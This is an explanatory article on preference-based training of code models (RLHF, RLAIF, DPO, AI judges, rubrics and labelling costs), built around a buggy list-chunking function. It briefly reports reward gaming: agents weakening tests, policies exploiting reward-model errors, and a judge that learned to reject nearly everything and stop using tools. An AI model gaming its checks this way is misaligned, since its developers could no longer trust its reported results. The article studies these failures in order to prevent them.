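# RLAIF and RLHF for training code models: annotation cost, label quality and scale

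## How a model learns from preference labels

A code model is a language model that writes computer programs. In *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024), Jiang, Wang and colleagues define the basic task as producing source code *y* from a description *x* in ordinary language. Developers first train the model to predict what comes next in a very large body of existing code and text, so it learns to imitate bad code as well as good. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues illustrate this problem with a coding assistant in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). The assistant should be able to recognize and correct common programming mistakes, but the code it writes should resemble the best code in its training data, which may be rare.

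A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt is better, and training on these labels is one way to push a model towards better code. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people supply the labels. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model, here called the labelling model, supplies either the labels or scores in their place. Running the code, usually against tests, provides another training signal, called execution feedback.

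### Two programs for one prompt

Suppose a prompt asks for a Python function `chunk` that takes a list and a group size of at least 1, and splits the list into consecutive groups of that size. The last group may be shorter. A model writes two answers.

Program A:

```python
def chunk(items, size):
    """Split items into consecutive groups of the given size."""
    groups = []
    current_group = []
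    for item in items:
        current_group.append(item)
        if len(current_group) == size:
            groups.append(current_group)
            current_group = []
    return groups
```

Program B:

```python
def chunk(s, n):
    return [s[i:i+n] for i in range(0, len(s), n)]
```

Program A has a description, clear names and a loop that a beginner could follow. But it has a bug that drops any items left over at the end, because it stores a group only once the group is full. Given five items and a group size of two, it returns two groups and loses the fifth item. Program B is one dense line with no documentation, but it is correct. Someone who skims the two programs could easily choose A.

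### The training pipeline

The standard procedure comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models. Researchers had already used RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games, and later to improve text summaries. OpenAI applied it to whatever customers asked of a language model, in three steps.

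The first step is supervised fine-tuning. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses, and OpenAI trained GPT-3, its language model at the time, to imitate them. The training set had about 13,000 prompts.

The next step is to label responses from the fine-tuned model. The model writes several responses to each prompt, which differ because it samples its words at random. The simplest version uses two responses and one label. Ouyang and colleagues instead asked each contractor to rank between four and nine responses, which is quicker per comparison because a ranking of four contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36. They collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts and used the pairs to train a reward model, a second network that gives any response a numerical score.

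In the last step, reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model becomes the policy (the model being trained). It writes responses to another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model replaces the contractors at this step, so no person looks at the responses, and a limited number of labels can guide a long training run.

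The contractors preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The prompts were mostly requests for text, answers and ideas rather than code. Ouyang and colleagues describe instructions about code as very rare in the fine-tuning data, though the model could still follow some.

### From labels to scores

A label records only which response won. To get from wins to scores, reward models rely on a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score *r*, and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the gap between their scores:

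$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If program A has a score of 1.2 and program B a score of 0.4, the gap is 0.8 and σ(0.8) is about 0.69. The model then predicts that A wins about 69 comparisons in 100. Adding 5 to both scores would not change this prediction, because it depends only on the gap.

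Training the reward model means finding scores that make the recorded labels likely. The quantity to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_D\big[\log \sigma(\Delta_\phi)\big], \qquad \Delta_\phi = r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)$$

where Δ_φ is the gap between the two scores, *D* is the set of labelled comparisons, *x* is the prompt, *y_w* is the response that won and *y_l* the one that lost. The function *r_φ* is the reward model, φ stands for its adjustable parameters, and 𝔼 means the average over the data. With the scores above, a label in favour of A gives a loss of −log 0.69, or about 0.37. A label in favour of B gives −log 0.31, or about 1.17, and so a much stronger push to change the scores. The network is usually a copy of the fine-tuned model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs one number instead of a prediction of the next word.

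The assumption of a single hidden score is strong. *Lecture 8*, on preference data, from the website of a textbook on RLHF, lists ways real preferences break it: they shift during labelling, they depend on how the question is framed, they can be circular, and they have several dimensions that the method reduces to one number. Programs A and B illustrate the last problem. If 69 labellers in 100 choose A, they may value readability and have overlooked the bug, or all 100 may have noticed the bug and 69 thought it minor. Both cases produce the same labels and therefore the same reward model.

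### From scores to a changed policy

The reinforcement learning step looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

In this formula, π_θ is the policy, with adjustable parameters θ, and π_θ(*y* | *x*) is the probability that it generates response *y* to prompt *x*. Only the prompts come from *D*; the policy generates the responses. The first term is the average score of those responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, π_ref, which is normally the model produced by supervised fine-tuning. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π_θ / π_ref) over the policy's responses, and β sets the weight of this penalty.

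Suppose the policy has become four times as likely as the reference to write program A. The natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39, so with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.14, which lowers A's score from 1.2 to 1.06. The penalty is there because a reward model is accurate only on responses similar to those it learned from. Rafailov and colleagues add that it keeps the policy from producing only a few high-scoring answers.

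How far can a modest preference move the policy? The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The best policy π* multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the score, then divides by *Z*(*x*), a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. If the reference policy was equally likely to write A and B, the best policy favours A by a factor of exp(0.8/β). This factor is about 2.2 at β = 1, which matches the 69-to-31 split in the labels, and nearly 3,000 at β = 0.1. Real training runs don't reach the exact solution, but small values of β are common. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) used 0.05 in a slightly different form of the objective. So a bug that slightly more than two thirds of labellers overlook can end up in almost everything the policy writes for that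 prompt.

The policy learns by trial and error. Ouyang and colleagues used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO); Lee and colleagues, at Google, used a simpler one called REINFORCE. In REINFORCE, the policy writes a complete response and the reward model scores it once, at the end. The update raises the probability of every token (a word or fragment of a word) in the response if the score is higher than a separate network predicted, and reduces it if the score is lower. This feedback is imprecise for programs. Program A needs one more step before its last line, but the score doesn't identify where the step is missing, so the probability of the correct lines rises or falls with the rest of the program.

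### Skipping the reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. The derivation starts from the exact solution above and turns it round, so that it gives the score in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

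*Z*(*x*) is very expensive to compute, since it is a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the gap between two scores, and both responses answer the same prompt, so the *Z*(*x*) terms cancel. Putting what remains into the reward-model loss gives a loss for the policy itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_D\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big], \qquad s_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

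The other symbols mean the same as before. The score is now s_θ, and a response has a positive score if the policy is more likely to write it than the reference was. At the start of training the two policies are identical, so every score is zero and the predicted probability that the winner is preferred is one half. Each update then raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with larger updates for pairs that the current scores rank incorrectly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

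In the DPO paper's experiments, which used models of up to 6 billion parameters and did not cover code, DPO did at least as well as RLHF with PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue. DPO needs much less compute because it uses no reward model and no fresh responses during training. However, the policy learns only from the pairs in the dataset, so it never receives a score for the new kinds of mistake it begins to make. Lambert observes in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that methods based on reinforcement learning continue to win out over far simpler alternatives. Like most of the field, he counts models trained with DPO as examples of RLHF, and the term RLAIF is used just as loosely.

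### Who supplies the label

These formulas need only triples of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one, which a language model can produce as well as a contractor can. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Constitutional AI* (2022), which introduced the term RLAIF. They wanted to train an assistant to avoid harmful answers without using human labels for harm. The only human guidance on harm was a short list of written principles, the constitution, and a few worked examples.

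Bai and colleagues began with a supervised stage. A model answered a prompt designed to draw out something harmful, criticised its own answer against a principle, and rewrote it. They then fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers. The fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each prompt, and a labelling model used a principle to choose between them. The rest of the pipeline, they write, "is exactly the same as RLHF".

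The first RLAIF system trained its reward model on one dataset containing 182,831 AI comparisons about harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. The two kinds of label could be combined because they have the same form.

AI labels often carry extra information because the labelling model assigns a probability to each option. Developers can keep these probabilities as a soft label, say 0.6 for program A and 0.4 for program B, instead of rounding them to a win for A. The reward-model loss is then the average of the losses for the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In the running example, training on a soft label of 0.6 for A reduces the score gap from 0.8 towards 0.41, where the predicted chance of A winning is 0.6. Bai and colleagues got much better results from soft labels than from rounded ones. Developers can also make soft labels from human judgements by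 having several people judge the same pair and keeping the share of votes, but they have to pay for each judgement.

One variant of RLAIF, which Lee and colleagues call direct RLAIF, changes the pipeline. The labelling model rates each new response from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, and that rating replaces the reward model's score. Using human labellers for this would be impractical, because someone would have to read every response the policy generates during training.

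### What is special about code

Somebody's judgement is the best evidence available of whether a summary or a piece of advice is good, because there is no independent check. A program can be tested by running it, which shows whether it crashes, how long it takes and whether it returns the right output for a given input. Running it does not show whether the names in the code make sense, whether a colleague could safely change the code next year, or whether the program does what the user wanted in a case that the prompt left vague. A human or a machine has to read the code to judge those qualities.

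Readers are also unreliable at spotting faults that running the code would reveal. Program A has no line that stores the last, incomplete group, but every line it does have looks right. A person with forty comparisons to finish can miss this, and so can a labelling model that only reads the text. A single test, `chunk([1, 2, 3, 4, 5], 2)`, exposes the fault. A test with four items would not, because both programs return the same two groups.

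Execution feedback can take the place of the reward model without changing the learning algorithm. *Lecture 5*, on reasoning models, from the same website as the lecture on preferences, gives an example in which the prompt asks for a function that returns the *n*th Fibonacci number, a test checks that the tenth is 55, and a program that passes earns a reward of 1. Developers can also turn test results into preference labels by marking a program that passes as preferred over one that fails, then train with DPO or a reward model.

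Most current recipes combine these signals. Tülu 3, a fully public training recipe, trains on about a million preference pairs, then runs a short stage of reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. Later reasoning models rely far more on checkable rewards, though Lambert notes that they still use large amounts of RLHF.

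## How an AI model labels code

The simplest way to get a preference label from a language model is to show it a prompt and two programs and ask which program is better. Other methods score one program at a time, or generate the two programs in a way that determines the label. Since 2025, many researchers have also given the labelling model task-specific criteria or a way to run the code.

### Comparing two programs

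Lee and colleagues developed their comparison procedure for summaries and chat replies, but it works on any text, including code. The labelling model's input has four parts: instructions describing the task, a few optional worked examples, the item to label with its two responses, and an ending such as "Preferred Response=". For `chunk`, the item would be the request for the function, followed by program A as response 1 and program B as response 2.

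A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, so the labelling model doesn't need to write out an answer. Lee and colleagues take the probabilities of "1" (program A) and "2" (program B) and rescale them to add up to 1. If "1" has a probability of 0.56, "2" has 0.24, and unrelated tokens share the other 0.20, program A gets 0.7 and program B gets 0.3.

The researchers also tried asking the labelling model to explain which response is better before they measured its preference. They added this explanation to the prompt, put the ending after it and took the probabilities as before. On summaries, this raised agreement with human labels from 76.1% to 77.5%. But adding eight worked examples to a prompt that already had detailed instructions reduced agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%.

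Labelling models tend to favour a response because of its position, so Lee and colleagues run every comparison twice, the second time with the order reversed, and average the results. Suppose program A gets 0.7 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. Its label is then

$$\frac{0.7 + 0.4}{2} = 0.55$$

and program B's is 0.45. In both runs the labelling model preferred whichever program came first, since B got 0.6 in the second. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label of 0.7 corresponds to a score gap of about 0.85 and a label of 0.55 to a gap of 0.20, so most of the apparent preference for A came from the order.

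Averaging cancels much of the effect of order but also hides its size. Two runs of 0.55 would produce the same label, even though order had no effect on the labelling model's answer. A second run also does not help if the labelling model fails to detect the missing last group both times.

One remedy is to show the labelling model what each program does. *BigCodeArena* (2025) includes a prompt for code that tells the model to act as a code reviewer and prioritise complete and accurate implementation of the requested features. The prompt includes each program's output along with its source. The model replies in a structured format with "A", "B" or "Tie" and its reasoning. Long inputs sometimes lead to malformed replies, which a second model has to repair. The output helps only if it shows the fault, and the output of the four-item test of `chunk` does not.

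### Scoring one program at a time

In standard RLAIF, the reward model learns from responses that the initial policy wrote. As training changes the policy, its responses look less like those examples, and the reward model's scores become less reliable. Lee and colleagues call such a reward model "stale". Developers can retrain it periodically on fresh responses, but this is slow.

Direct RLAIF avoids the problem by having the labelling model score every new response itself. Nobody fitted that model to the initial policy's responses, so it has no such examples to go out of date. The prompt for summaries describes 1 as awful and 10 as perfect, and ends with "SCORE:". Lee and colleagues take the probability of each number from 1 to 10, rescale the probabilities to add up to 1, and compute

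$$s(y\mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid y,x)$$

If the labelling model gives 6 a probability of 0.2, 7 a probability of 0.5 and 8 a probability of 0.3, the score is the weighted average, 7.1. A last step converts the score to a scale from −1 to 1, on which 7.1 becomes about 0.36 if the conversion is linear. The weighting matters because 7 may be the most likely number for many programs whose weighted scores differ.

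A single score is harder to get right than a comparison in one respect, because a 7 has to mean the same thing across thousands of programs that the labelling model scores separately. The labelling model also has to run throughout training, and Lee and colleagues used the smallest of their three models for this to save compute. Even a labelling model that cannot go stale does not stay adequate indefinitely. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team, argues that no fixed reward function remains effective as the policy becomes more capable, because the policy learns to exploit its errors.

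A labelling model can predict what would happen if the code ran, instead of rating its quality. *PIPer* (2025) trains a model to write shell scripts that install what a software project needs. GPT-4.1 receives a description of the machine, grading guidelines and a few graded examples, then predicts whether the script would finish without an error and how many imports would still be missing. The reward comes from this prediction, so nobody runs the script during training. Developers can run a sample of the scripts to see how often the predictions are right, but they cannot check a quality score such as 7 out of 10 this way.

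### Answering a checklist

In *Applying RLAIF for Code Generation with API-usage in Lightweight LLMs*, Dutta, Mahinder and colleagues (2024) replaced the single judgement with eight yes/no questions. The model being trained had to write short Python scripts that download an AI model from the Hugging Face website and use it. Running thousands of these scripts during training would have been too expensive. The researchers reasoned that a language model that struggles to write correct code may still be able to answer simple questions about it.

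GPT-3.5 was given the questions about each script one at a time, and the script's score was the share of "yes" answers. Each preference pair consisted of two scripts that the model in training wrote for the same instruction. Both were scored, and one was marked as accepted and the other as rejected. The pairs were then used to train a reward model in the usual way.

This is how the checklist might work on `chunk`, depending on whether the labelling model notices the bug in program A:

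| Question about the code | A, bug missed | A, bug noticed | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it functional? | yes | no | yes |
| Does it import everything it needs? | yes | yes | yes |
| Does it use the correct functions? | yes | yes | yes |
| Is it free of bugs and "code smells" (signs of poor design)? | yes | no | yes |
| Is it sufficient for the task? | yes | no | yes |
| Is the indentation correct? | yes | yes | yes |
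| Are the quotation marks correct? | yes | yes | yes |
| Does it use duplicate parameters in a function? | no | no | no |
| Score | 7/8 | 4/8 | 7/8 |

If the labelling model misses the bug, the two programs tie. Ties are likely with only nine possible scores, and Dutta and colleagues give no rule for them. If the model detects the bug, A loses three points for one fault, because three of the questions overlap. Worse, a literal "yes" to the last question earns a point for having duplicate parameters, which are a mistake, so a clean program can score at most 7/8. The questions about indentation, quotation marks and duplicate parameters mostly do not need a language model, since Python's parser catches most such errors without running the program.

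*CODESKILL* (2026) uses the same arithmetic. It trains a model to write reusable instructions, or "skills", for coding agents, which are language models that work on software in many steps by opening files, editing them and running commands. Part of the reward is the share of yes/no questions that a skill satisfies. The questions belong to several broader criteria, so a criterion with more questions counts for more. The other part is the improvement in an agent's results over its average from four attempts without the skill, which doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of the text.

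### Taking pairs from code changes

In all these procedures, a language model has to decide which program is better. *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen et al., 2024) largely avoids this decision by starting from a program and an improved version of it. Its system, CodeFavor, gets such pairs from two sources.

Commit-Instruct makes preference pairs from commits, which are saved changes to a project, each with a short message. A language model called the critic receives the message and the code before and after the change, and explains what changed. If the change is trivial or unclear, the critic discards it. Otherwise it writes an instruction that both versions could answer, rewrites both to make the difference clearer, and states the criterion on which the newer version is better. The newer version becomes the preferred response. Liu and colleagues used Llama-3-70B-Instruct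 as the critic and obtained 20,641 pairs from 22,469 Python commits.

Critic-Evol needs no human-written code. A weaker model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, wrote programs for 50,661 instructions, and the 70B model reviewed them. It rated 17.9% good enough to leave unchanged and revised the rest. This produced 41,595 pairs, each with the revision as the preferred response.

In both cases, the label depends on the assumption that the later version is better. Liu and colleagues claim only that this is often true, and neither procedure runs the code to check. A critic might rewrite program B as program A to make it easier to read, and the resulting pair would train a model to prefer code that drops the last group. Commit-Instruct also involves less human judgement than its name suggests, because the critic rewrites both versions before they are paired.

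Critic-Evol works less well when the same model writes and critiques the drafts. As its own critic, the 8B model approved 27.2% of its drafts. Preference models trained on the remaining pairs averaged 68.2% accuracy on a benchmark of correctness, efficiency and security, compared with 75.3% for the original two-model arrangement. Using the 70B model for both tasks gave 73.4%, so a stronger critic does not fully make up for the lack of a second model.

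Liu and colleagues used the pairs to train cheap labelling models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. They included every pair in both orders to reduce bias towards one position, and removed the comments from the Critic-Evol programs because a confident comment can make faulty code seem correct. When they put comments back into the test programs, one model's accuracy on correctness fell from 59.5% to 53.3%. The trained models also need a stated criterion to judge by. Without one, accuracy on security fell from 95.2% to 82.6% in one model and from 91.8% to 73.9% in another.

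### Writing criteria for each task

Dutta and colleagues asked the same eight questions about every script. Those questions are too general for a coding agent repairing a large project, where a good answer depends on which file is at fault and what other code relies on it. Recent systems therefore use a rubric, a written list of criteria for scoring responses, and often have a language model write a new one for each task.

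Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, had an agent explore the project's code before writing the rubric. Its criteria cover the extent of the changes, the requirements in the task description, signs of cheating such as weakened tests, and the expected behaviour when the code runs. Each criterion *i* has a weight *w_i* of 1 (nice to have), 2 (important) or 3 (must have). A second language model then reads a proposed patch, meaning the set of changes an agent submits, and marks each criterion as satisfied (*s_i* = 1) or not (*s_i* = 0). The score is

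$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

A rubric for `chunk` might require that the function keep a shorter last group (weight 3), preserve the order of the items (weight 2) and have a description (weight 1). Program A fails only the first criterion and scores 3/6, or 0.5. Program B lacks only the description and scores 5/6, or about 0.83. With equal weights, both would score two thirds. The rubric also prompts the model to check the last group, which the open question "which is better?" does not.

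Exploring the project made the criteria more specific. A rubric written from the task description alone referred to "the kbd role implementation file", while the agent's rubric named the class and the file to change. When Raghavendra and colleagues used rubrics to pick the best of 16 patches, leaving out the exploration reduced the share of solved tasks by 4.0 percentage points for patches from one model and 1.4 for another.

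A rubric can be so specific that it leads to a good solution being rejected because the rubric's author imagined a different one. Raghavendra and colleagues looked at patches that passed the project's tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. GPT-5 classified 54% of the rubric-based objections as useful, often because the patch missed the root cause or an unusual case, and the other 46% as redundant, too prescriptive or in conflict with the task. GPT-5 had also graded the patches, so this is not an independent check. The researchers used rubrics only to choose among finished patches and left training to future work.

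Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, used rubrics for training and applied them to an agent's individual steps. They wrote four rubrics by hand, which reward following a recommended workflow, finding useful information, planning ahead and avoiding errors. At each step the agent proposes three or five possible actions. An LLM judge (a language model prompted to compare or score responses) gives each action 0 to 4 points per rubric, and the agent carries out only the highest-scoring action. If the final patch passes the tests, the researchers add the whole run to a fine-tuning dataset.

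Single actions can be hard to tell apart, so Huang and colleagues also tried comparing stretches of five or seven steps, including their results. Longer stretches differ more, but a bad pattern of actions can continue until the next comparison. In both versions the judge is given the correct patch, so the method only works on tasks that somebody has already solved.

Other systems automate the writing of rubrics for an agent's steps. In *SWE-TRACE* (2026), a model writes criteria for each task that cover which parts of the code the agent should find, what kind of edit it should make, whether it keeps repeating ineffective checks, and how many steps it may take. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) gives the rubric writer several partial attempts at a task, along with their eventual results, and asks for one to six rubrics that would rank the attempts correctly. The judge can then use these rubrics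 to score later attempts at the same task before they finish.

### Training the judge to reason

Lee and colleagues asked an ordinary language model to explain its reasoning before answering. Newer judges are trained to reason through reinforcement learning, and for code, tests can show which answers are correct. *JURIST* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a judge with only 1.7 billion parameters that reads a problem and two programs, writes out its reasoning and picks one. During training, it receives a reward of 1 for picking a program that passes the tests, 0.5 for a wrong choice and 0 for an answer in the wrong format. After training, it judges programs without tests. To choose among more than two programs, it compares random pairs for up to eight rounds and selects the program with the most wins.

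A judge trained this way learns from old problems but has to judge new ones, which are harder and come with programs from stronger models. Qin and colleagues used a small set of newer examples to decide how much weight each old example should get in training. This raised the share of hard problems solved by 3.9 percentage points compared with simply adding the newer examples to the training data, which did not help.

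A judge trained on test results can then label code by reading it, without running tests, so it can be used where there are no good tests. *SWE-RM* (2025) points out that tests taken from real projects are often too specific, and sometimes unrelated to the problem the agent is supposed to fix, so relying on them limits the tasks available for training.

An AI judge can learn to give correct verdicts for bad reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) concludes that training on verdicts alone does not teach a judge to assess code correctness reliably, and reports large gains on code when training also checks the judge's reasoning. Checking only the reasoning also fails, because the judge starts giving verdicts that contradict its reasoning.

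### Letting the judge run the program

A judge model that can run code can use the results to check its assessment of a response. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduced TIR-Judge, which is trained with reinforcement learning to write and run code while it compares responses. It outperformed judges that reason only in text by up to 7.7% on pairwise comparisons.

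*Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) also requires evidence from the judge. Its judge, ARBITER, receives a competitive programming problem and one program, and can run its own tests in an isolated environment. It returns a verdict, a diagnosis and, if it detects a possible fault in the program's behaviour, code that generates an input on which the program should fail. For program A, that input could be five items and a group size of two.

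At first, Deng and colleagues rewarded the judge only for its verdict. Since 85% of the training programs were wrong, it could do well by rejecting nearly everything. Its tool use fell from 4.9 calls per program to fewer than one, and its accuracy on separate validation programs stayed between 56% and 58%. They then changed the reward so that correctly rejecting a program earns 0.05 and providing an input that makes it fail earns 0.75. The remaining 0.2 is split among a working generator, a legal input and the right type of failure.

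Under this reward, ARBITER still gets full credit for correctly accepting a program without any evidence, because successful runs cannot prove a program right the way one failing input proves it wrong. Training nevertheless raised its accuracy from 71.4% to 87.4% on 900 programs for contest problems, a third of which were correct. On the hard problems, tools alone raised accuracy only from 64.6% to 65.3%, and training then raised it to 84.5%. *PIPer* similarly found that giving an untrained judge tools to explore the project did not noticeably improve the model being trained.

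To judge software with a visual interface, an AI model may need to use the program as a person would. *The Verification Horizon* describes a judge that opens a generated web page in a browser and simulates a user's actions. The Qwen Team had found that judges reading only the source code could give code higher scores for being longer. The judge in *Trace2Eval* (2026) scores seven criteria from the source code, but needs to see the program running to score whether it executes, whether its data are authentic, how its interface behaves and how it presents information.

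Developers have begun to use these judges alongside tests in training. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes rewards that combine test results with a judge's check of the submitted patch. Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, trained its SWE-1.5 model with tests for correctness, rubrics for code quality and an agent that tries out product features in a browser. It also hired human experts to look for ways to fool all three.

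## What a label costs

A person needs several minutes and some programming experience to label a pair of programs, and most projects pay at least three people to judge each pair. A language model can do the same task with a few thousand tokens. This difference in price is one of the main reasons to use RLAIF, and it is larger for code than for ordinary text.

### How people label code

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA collected a public dataset of 40,476 human preference labels, 8,857 of them for code. The data company Scale AI recruited and managed the people who labelled the code. They had to have worked in software engineering, a stricter requirement than for general chat labellers. About a quarter were in the United States, a fifth in India and 15% in Egypt, whereas 57% of the general labellers were in the United States.

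For each task, a labeller read a conversation, averaging 3,343 characters, and two replies from different models, averaging 2,101 characters each. Labellers first flagged tasks to skip, such as those containing personal data. They then rated each reply from 1 to 5 for correctness, clarity, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness, and justified the helpfulness rating in 50 to 250 words. Finally, they compared the replies on a scale from −3 (response 1 is much better) to 3 (response 2 is much better) and explained their choice in a sentence or two. For code, they also had to consider whether the program had enough comments and followed an established style. They could search the web but not use a language model, and the published instructions do not require them to run the programs.

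Three to five people judged each pair independently. Wang and colleagues dropped a pair if anyone marked both replies as invalid. For each remaining pair, they kept the three votes that agreed most. They dropped the pair if those votes were more than 2 points apart, and otherwise averaged them and rounded the result.

Suppose three people compare the two `chunk` programs, with program B as response 2. Two of them notice that program A loses the last group and vote 3, because the instructions call for "much better" when one answer is entirely correct and the other contains a major mistake. The third misses the bug, likes A's clear names and votes −1. These votes are 4 points apart, so the project discards the pair after paying for three votes. If two more people vote 3 and 2, the three closest votes are all 3 and the project keeps the pair, but it has paid for five votes.

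Liu and colleagues timed this kind of work for CodePrefBench, the benchmark they built to test labelling models. They recruited 18 developers, two thirds with computer science degrees and 95% with more than two years of programming experience. A developer took 7.8 minutes per pair on average, and the slowest 1% of judgements took more than 26 minutes. Judging which program was correct took 6.8 minutes, while judging efficiency or security took about 9. The developers' notes suggest that correctness was quicker to judge because they could test a program by hand, while efficiency and security called for specialist knowledge.

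Three developers judged each pair, taking a total of 23.4 person-minutes. At that pace, three to five votes on each of HelpSteer3's 8,857 code pairs would take roughly 3,500 to 5,800 hours, not counting discarded pairs or the time spent writing justifications.

### Summaries and code compared

Lee and colleagues estimated the cost of labelling a pair of summaries at 2023 prices. They used GPT-4's prices, although their own labels came from Google's PaLM 2. GPT-4 cost $0.03 per 1,000 tokens of input and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens of output. An average prompt had 830 tokens, the model's explanation had 61, and each pair needed two runs to reverse the order. The cost in dollars was therefore

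$$2 \times \left(\frac{830}{1000}\times 0.03 + \frac{61}{1000}\times 0.06\right) \approx 0.06$$

Lee and colleagues based the price of human labels on Google Cloud's annotation service, which charged about $0.11 per 50 words. A post and its two summaries averaged 304 words, so one human label cost $0.67, nearly 12 times as much as one from the model. They left out the cost of training the labellers, the higher pay of experts and the work of setting up the model.

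Liu and colleagues estimated that paying three developers to label a pair of code samples costs $6.10 at California's minimum wage. Llama-3.1-405B, the largest model in their cost comparison, was about 100 times cheaper, and Llama-3-70B about 3,500 times. Their own 12-billion-parameter classifier, which outputs a single token, was 120,000 times cheaper than the developers.

A hundredth of $6.10 is about 6 cents, the same as Lee and colleagues' estimate for GPT-4. The wider gap for code therefore comes entirely from the human labels, which cost about nine times as much. Liu and colleagues paid for three votes where Lee and colleagues counted one, which accounts for a factor of three. The other factor of three comes from the price of a single judgement, which is $2.03 for a developer at the minimum wage, compared with $0.67 in Lee and colleagues' estimate. A person can read 304 words of prose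 in a minute or two, but judging a program means tracing what it does, thinking of inputs that might break it and perhaps running it. A language model's price depends on the number of tokens, and a token of code costs the same as a token of prose.

Even this comparison understates the relative cost of using developers. Google's price is what a customer pays, including overheads, while the developers' cost is calculated at the minimum wage, which is far below what experienced programmers can earn.

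The cost gap between human and model labels has also widened for text, because models have become cheaper. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann et al., 2026) reports costs of $0.083 per human label and about $0.001 per GPT-5.2 label for classifying German TikTok comments with a median length of 14 words. The human labels cost nearly 80 times as much, even though each takes a person only seconds.

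### Prices in late 2026

The pay of people who label code is poorly documented. On 5 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026) listed 350 open positions with a median advertised rate of $60 an hour and a typical range of $35 to $140, based on 221 distinct rates from 16 platforms. Actual earnings may differ, and the site can earn a commission when a reader signs up with a platform. According to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, the best-paying platform typically advertises 4.35 times as much as the lowest-paying one for the same kind of work.

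The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor, which sells training data to AI developers, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That averages about $133 per contractor, or a little over two hours' pay at $60 an hour. This is only a rough check, because the total covers many occupations and the average doesn't show how long anyone worked.

At $60 an hour, 23.4 minutes cost $23.40, nearly four times Liu and colleagues' figure. Across the range of advertised rates, the same time costs $13.65 to $54.60. A project that hires mainly in countries with lower wages may pay less, because Scale AI considers the regional cost of living when it sets pay.

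Composer 2.5, a coding model from the AI code editor company Cursor, can serve as an example of what a model's label costs. A post on DEV Community lists its fast version at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and its standard version at $0.50 and $2.50. An average HelpSteer3 code pair, with its conversation, has about 7,500 characters, or 1,900 tokens at four characters per token. If the model also reads 500 tokens of instructions and writes 500 tokens of reasoning each time, comparing the pair in both orders costs about 3 cents with the fast version and half a cent with the standard one. Having three developers compare the pair costs about 800 times as much as using the fast version. If the model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning each time, the fast version costs 16 cents and the ratio falls to about 140.

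| Item labelled | People | Model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair of summaries, 2023 prices (Lee and colleagues) | $0.67, one vote | $0.06, GPT-4 | 12 |
| Pair of programs, minimum wage (Liu and colleagues) | $6.10, three votes | $0.06, Llama-3.1-405B | 100 |
| Short comment, 2026 (Hakimi and colleagues) | $0.083 | $0.001, GPT-5.2 | 77 |
| Pair of programs, late 2026 (estimate) | $23.40, three votes | $0.03, Composer 2.5 fast | 800 |

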